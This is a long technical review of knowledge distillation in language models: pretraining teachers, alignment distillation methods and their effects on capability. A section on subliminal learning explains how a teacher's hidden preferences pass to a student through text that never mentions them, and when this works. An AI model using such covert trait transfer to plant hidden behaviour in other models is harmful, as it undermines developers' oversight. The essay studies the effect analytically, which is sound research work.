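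Experiments with the bigram model suggest why. Its training sequences contain trigger tokens. The same token follows a given trigger throughout a sequence, but that token changes between sequences, so the model can't memorise the pair and has to copy the following token from earlier in the sequence. The observed text already gives the right token with certainty. A teacher that assigns it a probability of 0.9 and spreads 0.1 over the others only adds noise, and the distilled students learned to copy less accurately.

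This weakness might distort measurements of how much capability post-training removes. Evaluators usually show base models a few worked examples, and a model that uses them poorly will score below its real ability. Suppose a distilled base model could answer 60% of the questions but scores 57% because it uses the examples poorly. If its instruct version scores 59% without needing any examples, post-training appears to have added 2 points when it actually removed 1.

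That is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt it explains much here. Finding a fact in a passage is a different skill from picking up an answer format. The weakness also appeared only when student and teacher were trained on the same data, whereas Llama 3.2's parent was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and the small models on at most 9 trillion.

Yuan and colleagues' results even suggest the opposite, that worked examples can help a distilled base model more than a plain one. With four worked examples, their distilled model scored 2.7 points below the plain one on MATH. With no examples and one attempt at each MATH-500 problem, the distilled model solved 3.2% and the plain one 13.0%. The two tests are not identical, however.

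### Distilling a model that already knows a lot

Llama 3.2 and the Minitrons inherited weights from larger models, so they already had considerable knowledge when distillation began. He et al. studied a similar situation, mid-training, a shorter phase between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on carefully chosen text.

The students were 1B models from the openly documented OLMo-2 family. Some started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, then trained on another 60 billion from the same data mixture.

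Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in students that started from random weights, but it improved reasoning and reduced recall in those that started from the checkpoint. With a 7B teacher, the students that started from the checkpoint averaged 36.1 on six reasoning tests, compared with 26.1 for plain training. On three tests that require the model to produce a fact without answer options, they averaged 29.0, compared with 30.3 for plain training.

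He and colleagues traced the difference to the teacher's uncertainty. They sorted facts into fifths by how spread out the teacher's probabilities were. By the end of plain pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. For most of the facts still to be learned, therefore, the teacher's probabilities were little help.

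For these facts, distillation weakens the signal from the text. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives it 0.10. Next-token training pushes its logit up by 0.98. With equal weight on both losses, the push is

$$0.5(1 - 0.02) + 0.5(0.10 - 0.02) = 0.53.$$

This is about half as strong, which is close to what He and colleagues measured for the least certain fifth.

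If the Minitron models followed this pattern, their distillation would have favoured reasoning over recall before post-training began. A base model with weaker recall has fewer facts to lose, so post-training could appear to do less damage. The comparison is imperfect because pruning damages some of what a model knows and may leave facts that are easy to relearn.

The trade-off may also depend on the teacher. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they continued training their checkpoint. Distillation scored 0.8 points higher on TriviaQA, while plain training did better on difficult mathematics. Their teacher was a base model, while He and colleagues used instruct models, which may be better for teaching problem solving. The students also differed in size and in how much prior distillation they had received.

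The proposed remedies conflict too. Goyal and colleagues improved copying by removing the distillation loss from the 15% of tokens on which the teacher was most certain. He and colleagues did roughly the reverse, using distillation only on the most certain 20%, and in mid-training this worked better than Goyal and colleagues' method. The Gemma 2 and Minitron developers describe no such selection.

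### The same post-training on plain and distilled models

The Gemma, Minitron, Busbridge and Yuan comparisons described here all use base models, as do Lu and Liu's main results. Goyal and colleagues continued into post-training but reported only mathematics scores for the post-trained models. He and colleagues' study is therefore the most direct evidence on whether distillation before post-training reduces the loss of capability.

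They put every mid-trained model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For the distilled models below, they weighted the teacher and the text equally. Each cell shows the scores before and after post-training, and the change in points.

| Test | Plain | Distilled, 7B teacher | Distilled, 13B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.6 → 32.3 (−11.3) | 49.5 → 42.2 (−7.3) | 47.5 → 36.1 (−11.4) |
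| TriviaQA | 56.7 → 53.3 (−3.4) | 53.9 → 51.9 (−2.0) | 54.2 → 54.1 (−0.1) |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 25.5 → 21.6 (−3.9) | 24.7 → 22.2 (−2.5) | 24.7 → 23.2 (−1.5) |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.1 → 52.4 (+1.3) | 61.9 → 60.2 (−1.7) | 55.3 → 55.0 (−0.3) |
| OpenBookQA | 51.8 → 52.4 (+0.6) | 61.8 → 57.4 (−4.4) | 56.2 → 56.4 (+0.2) |
| DROP | 29.8 → 32.7 (+2.9) | 41.9 → 38.4 (−3.5) | 33.1 → 35.7 (+2.6) |
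| GSM8K | 40.4 → 67.0 (+26.6) | 57.8 → 76.2 (+18.4) | 52.7 → 72.1 (+19.4) |

Factual recall best supports the idea that distilled pretraining protects a model from losses in post-training. The average score on the three recall tests fell by 2.8 points for the plain model, 1.6 for the model with the 7B teacher and 0.6 for the model with the 13B teacher. But the plain model also had the highest score before post-training. Afterward, it was level with the 7B-teacher model at about 27.4 and a point behind the 13B-teacher model.

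The MMLU results are less clear. Distillation from the 7B teacher reduced the drop in score by 4 points, but distillation from the 13B teacher did not reduce it at all. The plain model also probably did not lose 11 points' worth of knowledge, because its scores on ARC-Challenge and the harder MMLU-Pro rose slightly. Some of the drop may have come from how it answered MMLU questions after post-training.

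On other tests, distillation increased the measured cost while producing a better assistant. With the 7B teacher, it raised the GSM8K base score by 17.4 points and the instruct score by 9.2. The effect on the score change is therefore

$$P = 9.2 - 17.4 = -8.2.$$

DROP shows the same problem. The distilled model lost 3.5 points in post-training while the plain one gained 2.9, but the distilled model still finished 5.7 points ahead. Across the study's six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, the plain model lost an average of 1.7 points, the model distilled from the 7B teacher lost 2.4, and the model distilled from the 13B teacher lost 1.7. These results don't support a general claim that distilled pretraining reduces the capability lost in post-training.

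They also don't rule it out for Gemma 2. He et al. used distillation for only the last 60 billion of more than 4 trillion tokens, and their post-training comparison did not include the students distilled from random weights. Their teachers were instruct models, which may have passed on some assistant behaviour early. He et al. describe the post-training as having no further distillation, but larger models may still have written some of the fine-tuning responses. If they did, the comparison measures $P + I$, the effect of distilled pretraining when combined with distilled alignment, and not $P$ alone.

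### Very long pretraining

The amount of pretraining these models received could also increase the loss of capability. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that, past some point, more pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. He et al. similarly caution that a stronger base model does not always become a stronger model after alignment.

The small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models are obvious candidates for this problem because their developers trained them on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data. A common rule of thumb for that amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.2 1B may have been trained on several thousand. If overtraining made these models fragile, either something else in their training offset the damage or the published tests missed it.

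Distillation might help by reducing the amount of pretraining a model needs. Goyal and colleagues' distilled model outperformed, on average, a model trained without distillation on twice as much text, so a developer could use a teacher to reach the same quality and stop training sooner. Google and Meta instead combined distillation with very long training runs. NVIDIA's retraining runs were short, but the Minitron models inherited their weights from parent models already trained on trillions of tokens, and may have inherited the parents' fragility too.

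## Can a pretraining teacher pass on assistant behaviour too?

A pretraining teacher can probably pass on assistant behaviour if it is an instruct model. In two studies, students that learned from post-trained teachers during pretraining were better at mathematics and code before any post-training of their own. Other experiments have passed a teacher's preferences to a student through text that never mentions them. None of these studies tested the small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 or Minitron models, and neither Google nor Meta discloses whether it used an instruct model as a teacher in pretraining.

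Researchers measure capability loss relative to the base model. If the base model already behaves partly like an assistant, that measurement leaves out any earlier changes in capability.

### Students of post-trained teachers

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral AI made its 14B, 8B and 3B models by repeatedly pruning the 24B Mistral Small 3.1 and retraining each smaller model on a teacher's probabilities. For the 3B model, the researchers compared the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 with its post-trained versions as teachers. The post-trained teachers produced a better base student, with large gains in mathematics and code, small gains on questions about images, and almost none on MMLU and TriviaQA.

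Post-training changes scores in a similar way. When NVIDIA post-trained its later Minitron models, their mathematics and code scores rose steeply while their MMLU scores barely changed. The 3B student may have gained some of the same kind of improvement from its teacher, before any post-training of its own.

Goyal and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B as teachers for a 1B student: the base model, the instruct model, and one trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both post-trained teachers produced better students than the base model did, and the reasoning model produced the best one. Its student led in mathematics and code and also on general tests such as HellaSwag and ARC, which surprised the researchers. They had reason to expect the base model to be the best teacher, because pretraining consists of continuing documents, which is what a base model does, and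 earlier work had found that instruct and reasoning models produce less varied text.

Both studies measured skills, but neither reports whether the students of post-trained teachers were more likely, before their own post-training, to answer a question, follow an instruction or refuse a request. The simplest explanation is that the post-trained teachers were better at mathematics and passed that on. Concluding that they also passed on assistant behaviour requires a further argument.

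### How behaviour could pass through ordinary text

An instruct model's next-token probabilities differ from its base model's even when the text is a web page. As an invented example, suppose a page contains the line "What is the capital of Australia?" and the student has to predict how the next line begins. Each kind of continuation counts as a single token here.

| Next line | Student | Base teacher | Instruct teacher | Push from base teacher | Push from instruct teacher |
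|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Another question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Something else | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The base teacher treats the page as a possible list of quiz questions. The instruct teacher expects an answer, and its student learns to expect one too. If $q_B$ and $q_I$ are the probabilities from the base and instruct teachers and $p$ is the student's, the push on each logit splits into two parts:

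$$q_I(x) - p(x) = \big[q_B(x) - p(x)\big] + \big[q_I(x) - q_B(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is ordinary pretraining distillation. The second is the change that post-training made to the teacher, so the student receives a little alignment distillation wherever the teacher's predictions differ before and after post-training. If the loss also includes a next-token term, with weight $\alpha$ on distillation, the second bracket is multiplied by $\alpha$. Gemma 2's pretraining loss has no next-token term, so this reduction doesn't apply.

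A developer can also pass on assistant behaviour through the pretraining text. Goyal and colleagues note that synthetic text from teacher models is now a common addition to pretraining data, and describe this as another form of distillation. In one of their experiments, the student was trained to predict a single token sampled from the teacher at each position, and even this beat standard pretraining. A model pretrained without a designated teacher can therefore still have learned from a chatbot that wrote some of its training text. That could apply to Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, the nearest examples of plain pretraining in these families, although there is no evidence of how much such text their training data contained.

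### What the base score would hide

If an instruct teacher changes the student during pretraining, comparing the base and instruct models misses that change, because the base model already includes it. The invented scores below show how the comparison could miss gains as well as losses.

| Test | Base student, base teacher | Base student, instruct teacher | After post-training | Measured change | Full change |
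|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 35 | 60 | +25 | +40 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 47 | 46 | −1 | −4 |

The second student lost 4 points of recall in becoming an assistant, three of them during pretraining. An outsider who saw only this student would conclude that it lost just 1 point.

The factual recall results from He and colleagues roughly fit this pattern, but a base teacher equally uncertain about rare facts might have had the same effect.

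Output diversity could be a more serious blind spot. If instruct teachers produce less varied text and their students copy this, the students' base checkpoints will already produce less varied text, and post-training will appear to have reduced diversity only a little. This would work against the gain in diversity that Goyal and colleagues found with a base teacher.

The familiar-teacher effect would also be more plausible if the pretraining teacher were an instruct model, because the student would already have been trained on an assistant's word choices.

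### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

The strongest evidence that behaviour can pass through ordinary-looking outputs comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

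Cloud and colleagues explained this by assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses the squared difference between their logits as the loss. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the logits respond to each weight. On any text, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

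$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its logits respond differently and this is no longer guaranteed. Cloud and colleagues also failed to pass preferences between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary.

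Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is helpful but not necessary. They used small base models, mainly from the open Pythia family, and fine-tuned the teachers to have a favourite animal. They then trained students on the teachers' number sequences and compared each one with control students that had learned from an unbiased model. A run counts as a success if the student's probability for the animal was higher than every control's.

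| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

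Preferences passed between unrelated models far more often than expected by chance, but the effect was usually small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift (2026)* also found much weaker transfer across models than within one.

#### Passing on probabilities instead of samples

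Pretraining distillation gives the student far more information than a list of sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues also tested a setup much closer to pretraining distillation. The student received the first 64 tokens of a document from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, and wrote a continuation. The teacher then supplied its probabilities for every position. The student still learned the teacher's favourite animal when the researchers removed text that mentioned it. Starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

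This transfer is easier to explain than the transfer in the number experiments. Tokens related to the fine-tuned teacher's favourite animal were among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as they were in the untuned model. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. A little remained between copies of the same model, but there was almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one. The student therefore learned much of the preference directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the text didn't mention it. Assistant behaviour would have similar signals, such as the probabilities of words that begin an answer, a hedge or a refusal.

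*Beyond Owls (2026)* suggests that a student picks up the form of a teacher's responses more easily than the ability to do the task. The teacher had learned a numerical task whose answers were four integers, and the researchers filtered the task's digits and prompt words out of the transfer data. A student trained on the teacher's sampled tokens failed to learn the task but gave answers in the right format 100% of the time, up from 0.1% before training. A student trained to match the teacher's logits also learned part of the task. Its average error was 3.73, compared with 1.05 for the teacher and 5.46 for always predicting the mean.

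#### How far the evidence stretches

Most of these experiments involve a single narrow trait, usually a favourite animal, and Tang and colleagues did most of their detailed work on models with 160 million parameters. Learning to behave like an assistant is a much broader change. But traits can also pass through more practical text than number sequences. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable (2026)*, preferences passed through solutions to GSM8K problems and general instruction data.

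Nief and colleagues give stronger reasons for doubt. In their experiments, subliminal learning appeared only when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals fixed. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. The effect also weakened when the system prompt changed. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its responses when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, against a baseline of 8.9%. Similarly, a student trained on web pages might show little of what it had learned when used in a chat. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, the parent of Llama 3.2 and two of the Minitrons.

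Tang and colleagues contradict the first of these findings, since they passed on a preference while training all of Pythia-160M's weights. The disagreement matters less for pretraining distillation than it seems, because Nief and colleagues trained their students on sampled numbers, whereas a student that receives the teacher's full probabilities need not rely on hidden signals.

### Do pruned students share a start with their teachers?

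None of these studies tested subliminal learning in a pruned student, so we have to infer the answer. In the original experiments, teacher and student began as identical copies. The Minitron models come fairly close, because they inherited their weights from their teachers, directly or through another pruned model. The Llama 3.2 models inherited weights from only one of their two teachers. As far as Google reports, Gemma 2 2B and 9B inherited none.

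Even the closest of these pairs does not meet the condition exactly. Removing layers or channels changes how the logits respond to the remaining weights, so the inequality above no longer has to hold. Training must also first repair the damage from pruning, which probably requires much larger changes than copying the teacher's manner. The student then trains on billions or trillions of tokens, which moves it further from the common starting point. A pruned student probably falls in the wide range between the "same model" and "different sizes" rows of the table.

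For logit distillation, where the student's weights came from may not matter much. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a shared starting point when the student learned from probabilities. Goyal and colleagues don't describe pruning their 1B students, which still benefited from post-trained teachers. The kind of model used as the teacher probably matters more.

### Which teachers did the developers use?

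| Developer | Disclosed pretraining teacher | Base or instruct? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "A large model" for Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Not stated |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | The parent model for each Minitron | Almost certainly base |

NVIDIA's case is the clearest because Sreenivas and colleagues measured the parents as base models, and their teacher correction would probably have weakened any assistant behaviour. Some doubt remains about the first Minitrons, because their parent, Nemotron-4 15B, may have seen some question-and-answer examples late in pretraining.

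Goyal and colleagues state that Gemma and Llama 3.2 both used base teachers. They did most of their work at Meta, so they may have known this about Llama 3.2, but the announcement they cite does not confirm it. For Gemma, they cite the reports on the first and third generations, but *Gemma 2* does not specify whether its teacher was a base model. Base teachers were the conventional choice in 2024 and are the better guess for both families.

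Even a detailed report can leave room for doubt. *Ministral 3* names Mistral Small 3.1 as the pretraining teacher for every released size without plainly stating which version. The base models' scores are suggestive:

| Test | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | Ministral 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
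| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |

The 3B model outscores its parent, which is eight times its size, in mathematics but trails it by 20 points on trivia. A post-trained teacher could produce this pattern, but so could retraining on text with more mathematics.

If Google and Meta used base teachers, the published base scores are a fair baseline for measuring how much post-training lowers performance. If they used instruct teachers, those scores already include some of the effects of alignment distillation, so a small change after post-training is weak evidence about the total effect. Testing the public base models for assistant behaviour would help show which kind of teacher was used, for example by giving them questions without chat formatting and counting how often they answer. This test would not be conclusive on its own, because a base model can also learn to answer questions from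 chatbot conversations in its pretraining text.

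## What does alignment distillation do when the base model is held fixed?

Several research teams have aligned the same small base model with and without a larger teacher, so differences in pretraining cannot explain their results. The best methods matched the capability scores of ordinary preference training or beat them by up to about two points. Simpler methods, such as matching the teacher's probabilities, sometimes did worse. In the two most detailed comparisons, though, ordinary preference training reduced capability only slightly, so there was little loss for a teacher to prevent.

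### Zephyr and its missing baseline

Tunstall and colleagues made Zephyr by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo and ratings from GPT-4. They ran four academic tests, partly to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the base model's reasoning and truthfulness. One of these, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table compares Zephyr with Mistral AI's instruct model, which has the same base model.

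| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Zephyr | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.5 | 62.0 | +7.5 |
| HellaSwag | 75.6 | 84.5 | +8.9 |
| MMLU | 55.4 | 61.4 | +6.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.3 | 57.4 | +1.2 |

The gaps are large, but the comparison has no scores for the base Mistral 7B, so it does not show whether post-training lowered either model's scores. Tunstall and colleagues also list Mistral's instruct model as fine-tuned by distillation. If that is right, both models learned from a teacher model, and the differences come from other parts of their post-training.

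The project also showed that a model can learn unwanted habits from a teacher's text. After training on all 1.47 million dialogues, the model tended to capitalise words incorrectly. It also began answers to simple questions, such as how to clean a car, by saying it had no personal experiences. The team corrected the capitalisation and filtered out most of the dialogues.

### How advantage-guided distillation works

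Gao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. Their main method, advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA), uses two versions of the same teacher. Their Llama experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 1B as the student.

They first fine-tuned both models on the same 10,000 pairs of instructions and responses. They kept one copy of the fine-tuned teacher as a reference and trained another copy with DPO, which gave them an aligned teacher. The fine-tuned student then wrote a response to each prompt in the preference data. At every position in the response, the researchers compared the two teachers' probabilities for the next token:

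$$A(x) = \beta \log \frac{q_D(x)}{q_R(x)}.$$

Here $q_D$ is the aligned teacher's probability for token $x$, $q_R$ is the reference teacher's, and $\beta$ is the constant from the teacher's DPO training. The advantage $A$ is positive if preference training made the teacher more likely to choose the token, and negative if less likely.

The student's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma \sum_{t}\sum_{x} p(x)\log\frac{q_D(x)}{q_R(x)}.$$

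The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred response. The second part sums the log ratios at every position $t$ of the student's own response, weighted by the student's probabilities $p$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the second part counts.

Suppose a user asks how to clean a car, and the student is generating the first word of its answer. "Wash" begins a useful answer, "I" begins a remark about personal experience, and "Cars" begins a general statement. The probabilities are invented. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes the student's logits.

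| First word | Reference teacher | Aligned teacher | Student | Push from ADPA | Push from matching the aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Cars | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.07 | 0 |

ADPA pushes each logit by the student's probability for that token multiplied by the difference between the token's log ratio and the student's average log ratio. The logit for "Cars" rises slightly because alignment did not lower the teacher's probability for it but did lower the teacher's probability for the token the student usually picks.

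Matching the aligned teacher would train the student to copy all of its predictions, including those it already made before preference training. The advantage leaves out whatever the two teachers have in common, so the student mainly learns what preference training changed.

The advantage term does not keep the student close to its starting point, so the student could maximise the term by putting all its probability on the token with the largest advantage. Gao and colleagues include the fine-tuning term to prevent this and to preserve basic capabilities. When they raised $\gamma$ above 3 for a 1.8-billion-parameter student, its responses scored lower on a reward model.

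### ADPA against DPO

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. They also tested ADPA+, which first trains the student to match the aligned teacher's probabilities on both preferred and rejected responses, then applies ADPA.

The table gives results for DPO-MIX-7K first and HelpSteer2 second. The capability column shows the average change in points from the starting student on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, Winogrande and GSM8K. It leaves out the sixth test, TruthfulQA, because that test measures whether a model avoids misconceptions, which is close to what preference data train it to do. The starting student scored 3.29 on MT-Bench.

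| Method | What the teacher supplied | MT-Bench | Change on five capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing beyond the dataset | 3.40; 3.38 | 0.0; −0.3 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher-written responses | Text | 3.74; 3.44 | −0.4; −0.8 |
| Matching on both responses | Probabilities | 3.50; 3.44 | +0.3; −1.3 |
| ADPA | Advantages | 3.88; 3.62 | +0.2; −0.2 |
| ADPA+ | Probabilities, then advantages | 4.02; 3.99 | +0.2; +0.1 |

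ADPA improved chat ratings more than DPO did and kept slightly more capability, so its capability scores didn't hold up merely because the student had learned less. On Gao and colleagues' six-test average, ADPA beat DPO by 0.7 points with DPO-MIX-7K and 0.1 with HelpSteer2. About two-thirds of the 0.7-point lead came from TruthfulQA.

DPO alone lowered scores on the other five tests very little, if at all, so a teacher could help there only by raising them. The starting student also appears to be the fine-tuned version. If so, these changes don't include any loss from the first round of fine-tuning.

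The HelpSteer2 results include one large loss, on MMLU, and the preferred responses are a more likely cause than the teacher. MMLU was 34.3 after DPO, but 29.9 after matching the teacher on both responses and 31.5 after ADPA. Fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's preferred responses without a teacher gave 30.8, and both distilled methods included that same fine-tuning term.

ADPA+ also recovered the lost points. It started with the student that scored 29.9 on MMLU and finished at 35.2, the best score of any method on this dataset. The student had probably become worse at answering in the test's format and then recovered, since a second round of training on the same prompts is unlikely to have retaught it a thousand or so exam facts.

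ADPA+ did worse than DPO on two tests, GSM8K and Winogrande. On GSM8K it scored 5.2 and 4.5, against 6.6 and 5.7 for DPO and 6.8 for the starting student. All of these scores are low, and the differences amount to 15 to 30 problems. On Winogrande it scored 59.9 and 60.1, the lowest of any method on each dataset, against 61.3 and 62.0 for DPO and 60.5 for the starting student.

Gao and colleagues do not say who wrote or ranked the responses in the two datasets, so the DPO students may also have learned indirectly from larger models. Gao and colleagues tested three other students, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, but report only chat results for them.

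### A teacher with a different vocabulary

ADPA compares probabilities token by token, which requires the teacher and student to split text in the same way. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, cross-tokenizer preference distillation, finds the shortest stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. If the teacher splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful" and the student splits it into "unhelp" and "ful", the whole word is one stretch. Each model's probability for the word is the product of its two token probabilities, and the method can compare these products.

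They then train the student with a version of DPO that uses the teacher in two ways. A pair of specially trained teachers, one taught to prefer the good responses and one taught to prefer the bad ones, decides how much each stretch should count. The ordinary teacher also replaces the frozen copy of the student in the DPO loss. Let $r$ be the log of how many times likelier a model finds the preferred response than the rejected one. DPO gives each pair of responses the weight

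$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_{\text{ref}} - r_{\text{student}}\,]\big).$$

In ordinary DPO, the reference and the student start out identical, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. When the teacher is the reference, the student learns most from the pairs that the teacher ranks more confidently than the student does. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the teacher's $r$ is 15 higher than the student's, and 0.18 if it is 15 lower.

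Nguyen and colleagues give scores for the untouched base models, so their results show the loss of capability directly. The teachers were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 14B for Llama 3.1 8B. The five tests are the same as before.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, five tests | Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, five tests | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +6.5 |
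| DPO | +0.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +7.0 |
| DPO with token weights (TIS-DPO) | +1.1 | +5.8 | +2.1 | +8.7 |
| Logit matching, DSKD | −0.1 | +3.1 | −1.1 | +6.6 |
| Logit matching, ULD | −0.3 | +3.5 | −0.6 | +5.1 |
| Logit matching, Multi-Level OT | +0.1 | +4.1 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
| Cross-tokenizer preference distillation | +1.4 | +8.7 | +3.4 | +10.0 |

Cross-tokenizer distillation did best for both students, but again there was no drop in the average for it to prevent, since fine-tuning and DPO both raised the average. For the 1B student, much of distillation's advantage over DPO on the five tests may come from weighting tokens, because TIS-DPO also weights tokens and did nearly as well, though Nguyen and colleagues class it as ordinary preference training.

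The three logit-matching methods adapt ordinary distillation to models with different vocabularies. All three scored below DPO for both students, and two of them left the students slightly worse than their base models on the five tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, DSKD lowered HellaSwag by 2.8 points and Winogrande by 2.6. These are the clearest cases here of alignment distillation harming capability more than DPO does.

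A bad training signal can do much more harm. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the teacher's weights with random ones, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.1 on MMLU, 13 points below its base model. Using the student instead of the teacher as the reference lowered the six-test average from 67.4 to 65.3, about what plain DPO scored. The benefit therefore depends on how the method uses the teacher.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the DPO comparison used UltraFeedback, the same collection of GPT-4 ratings that Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr. DPO was therefore already a form of alignment distillation, and the experiment compares a smaller amount of distillation with a larger one. Second, some of the reported standard errors are too small. Nguyen and colleagues give 0.13 points for Llama 3.1 8B's base score of 50.3 on GSM8K, but on a test of 1,319 problems the standard error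 should be about 1.4. The new method's 2.6-point lead over DPO on that test could be partly luck.

### Which teacher works best?

*Ministral 3* compares two internal versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers during the student's supervised fine-tuning. One teacher had only supervised fine-tuning, while the other also had preference training. The paper reports that the preference-tuned teacher was always substantially better, and that the advantage persisted after the student had its own preference training. It gives no figures for this comparison and does not specify which tests improved.

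Gao and colleagues ran a similar test and reported figures, but only for chat quality. When they replaced the DPO-trained teacher with one fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, their students' MT-Bench ratings fell by 0.21 to 0.46. Ministral 3's result also shows that later preference training does not make up the difference. Neither result shows whether the better teacher also preserved more capability.

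The best teacher can also differ between stages. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 was a better pretraining teacher for Ministral 3 than the more capable Mistral Medium 3, but the students benefited from the stronger model in post-training.

Matching a teacher's probabilities also made fine-tuning more stable for the smallest student, the 3B model. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples left it verbose, repetitive and prone to responses that never ended. Matching the probabilities of Magistral Small 1.2, a reasoning model, reduced the verbosity and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. The 3B base was also more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than the larger ones. This suggests that a teacher could matter more for very small models, although verbose or repetitive output doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge.

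### Does training on the student's own text cause less forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses, causes less forgetting. On-policy distillation also trains a student on its own responses, so it might share this benefit.

The loss functions suggest one reason. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.01. Fine-tuning on teacher-written text pushes that token's logit up by $0.9 - 0.01 = 0.89$ on average. With the reverse KL loss, the average push is

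$$p(x)\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = 0.01\,(2.22 + 4.50) = 0.07.$$

This is about 13 times weaker because the student's own probability multiplies everything else. On-policy training therefore begins with choices the student already makes fairly often and changes the rest gradually. Teacher-written text can require large changes at once, including in phrasing unrelated to being helpful. But even a small change in how the model chats could greatly affect what it can recall, because both depend on the same weights.

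Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on teacher-written responses lowered HellaSwag by 1.9 points with DPO-MIX-7K and 2.6 with HelpSteer2. ADPA, which uses the student's own responses for its advantage term, raised it by 0.3 and 0.9. The two methods also have different losses, so the source of the text may not explain the difference in scores. ADPA isn't fully on-policy, because it uses responses the student generated once, before ADPA began, and doesn't update them as the student changes.

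The ADPA experiments with a 1.8-billion-parameter student varied the source of the text alone, but measured only chat quality. GPT-4 compared each version's responses with those of the standard ADPA student, so a 50% win rate means GPT-4 judged them equally good.

| Text used for the advantages | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Student's own responses | 50.0% |
| Dataset's rejected responses | 49.1% |
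| Dataset's preferred responses | 30.6% |
| Teacher's responses | 30.5% |

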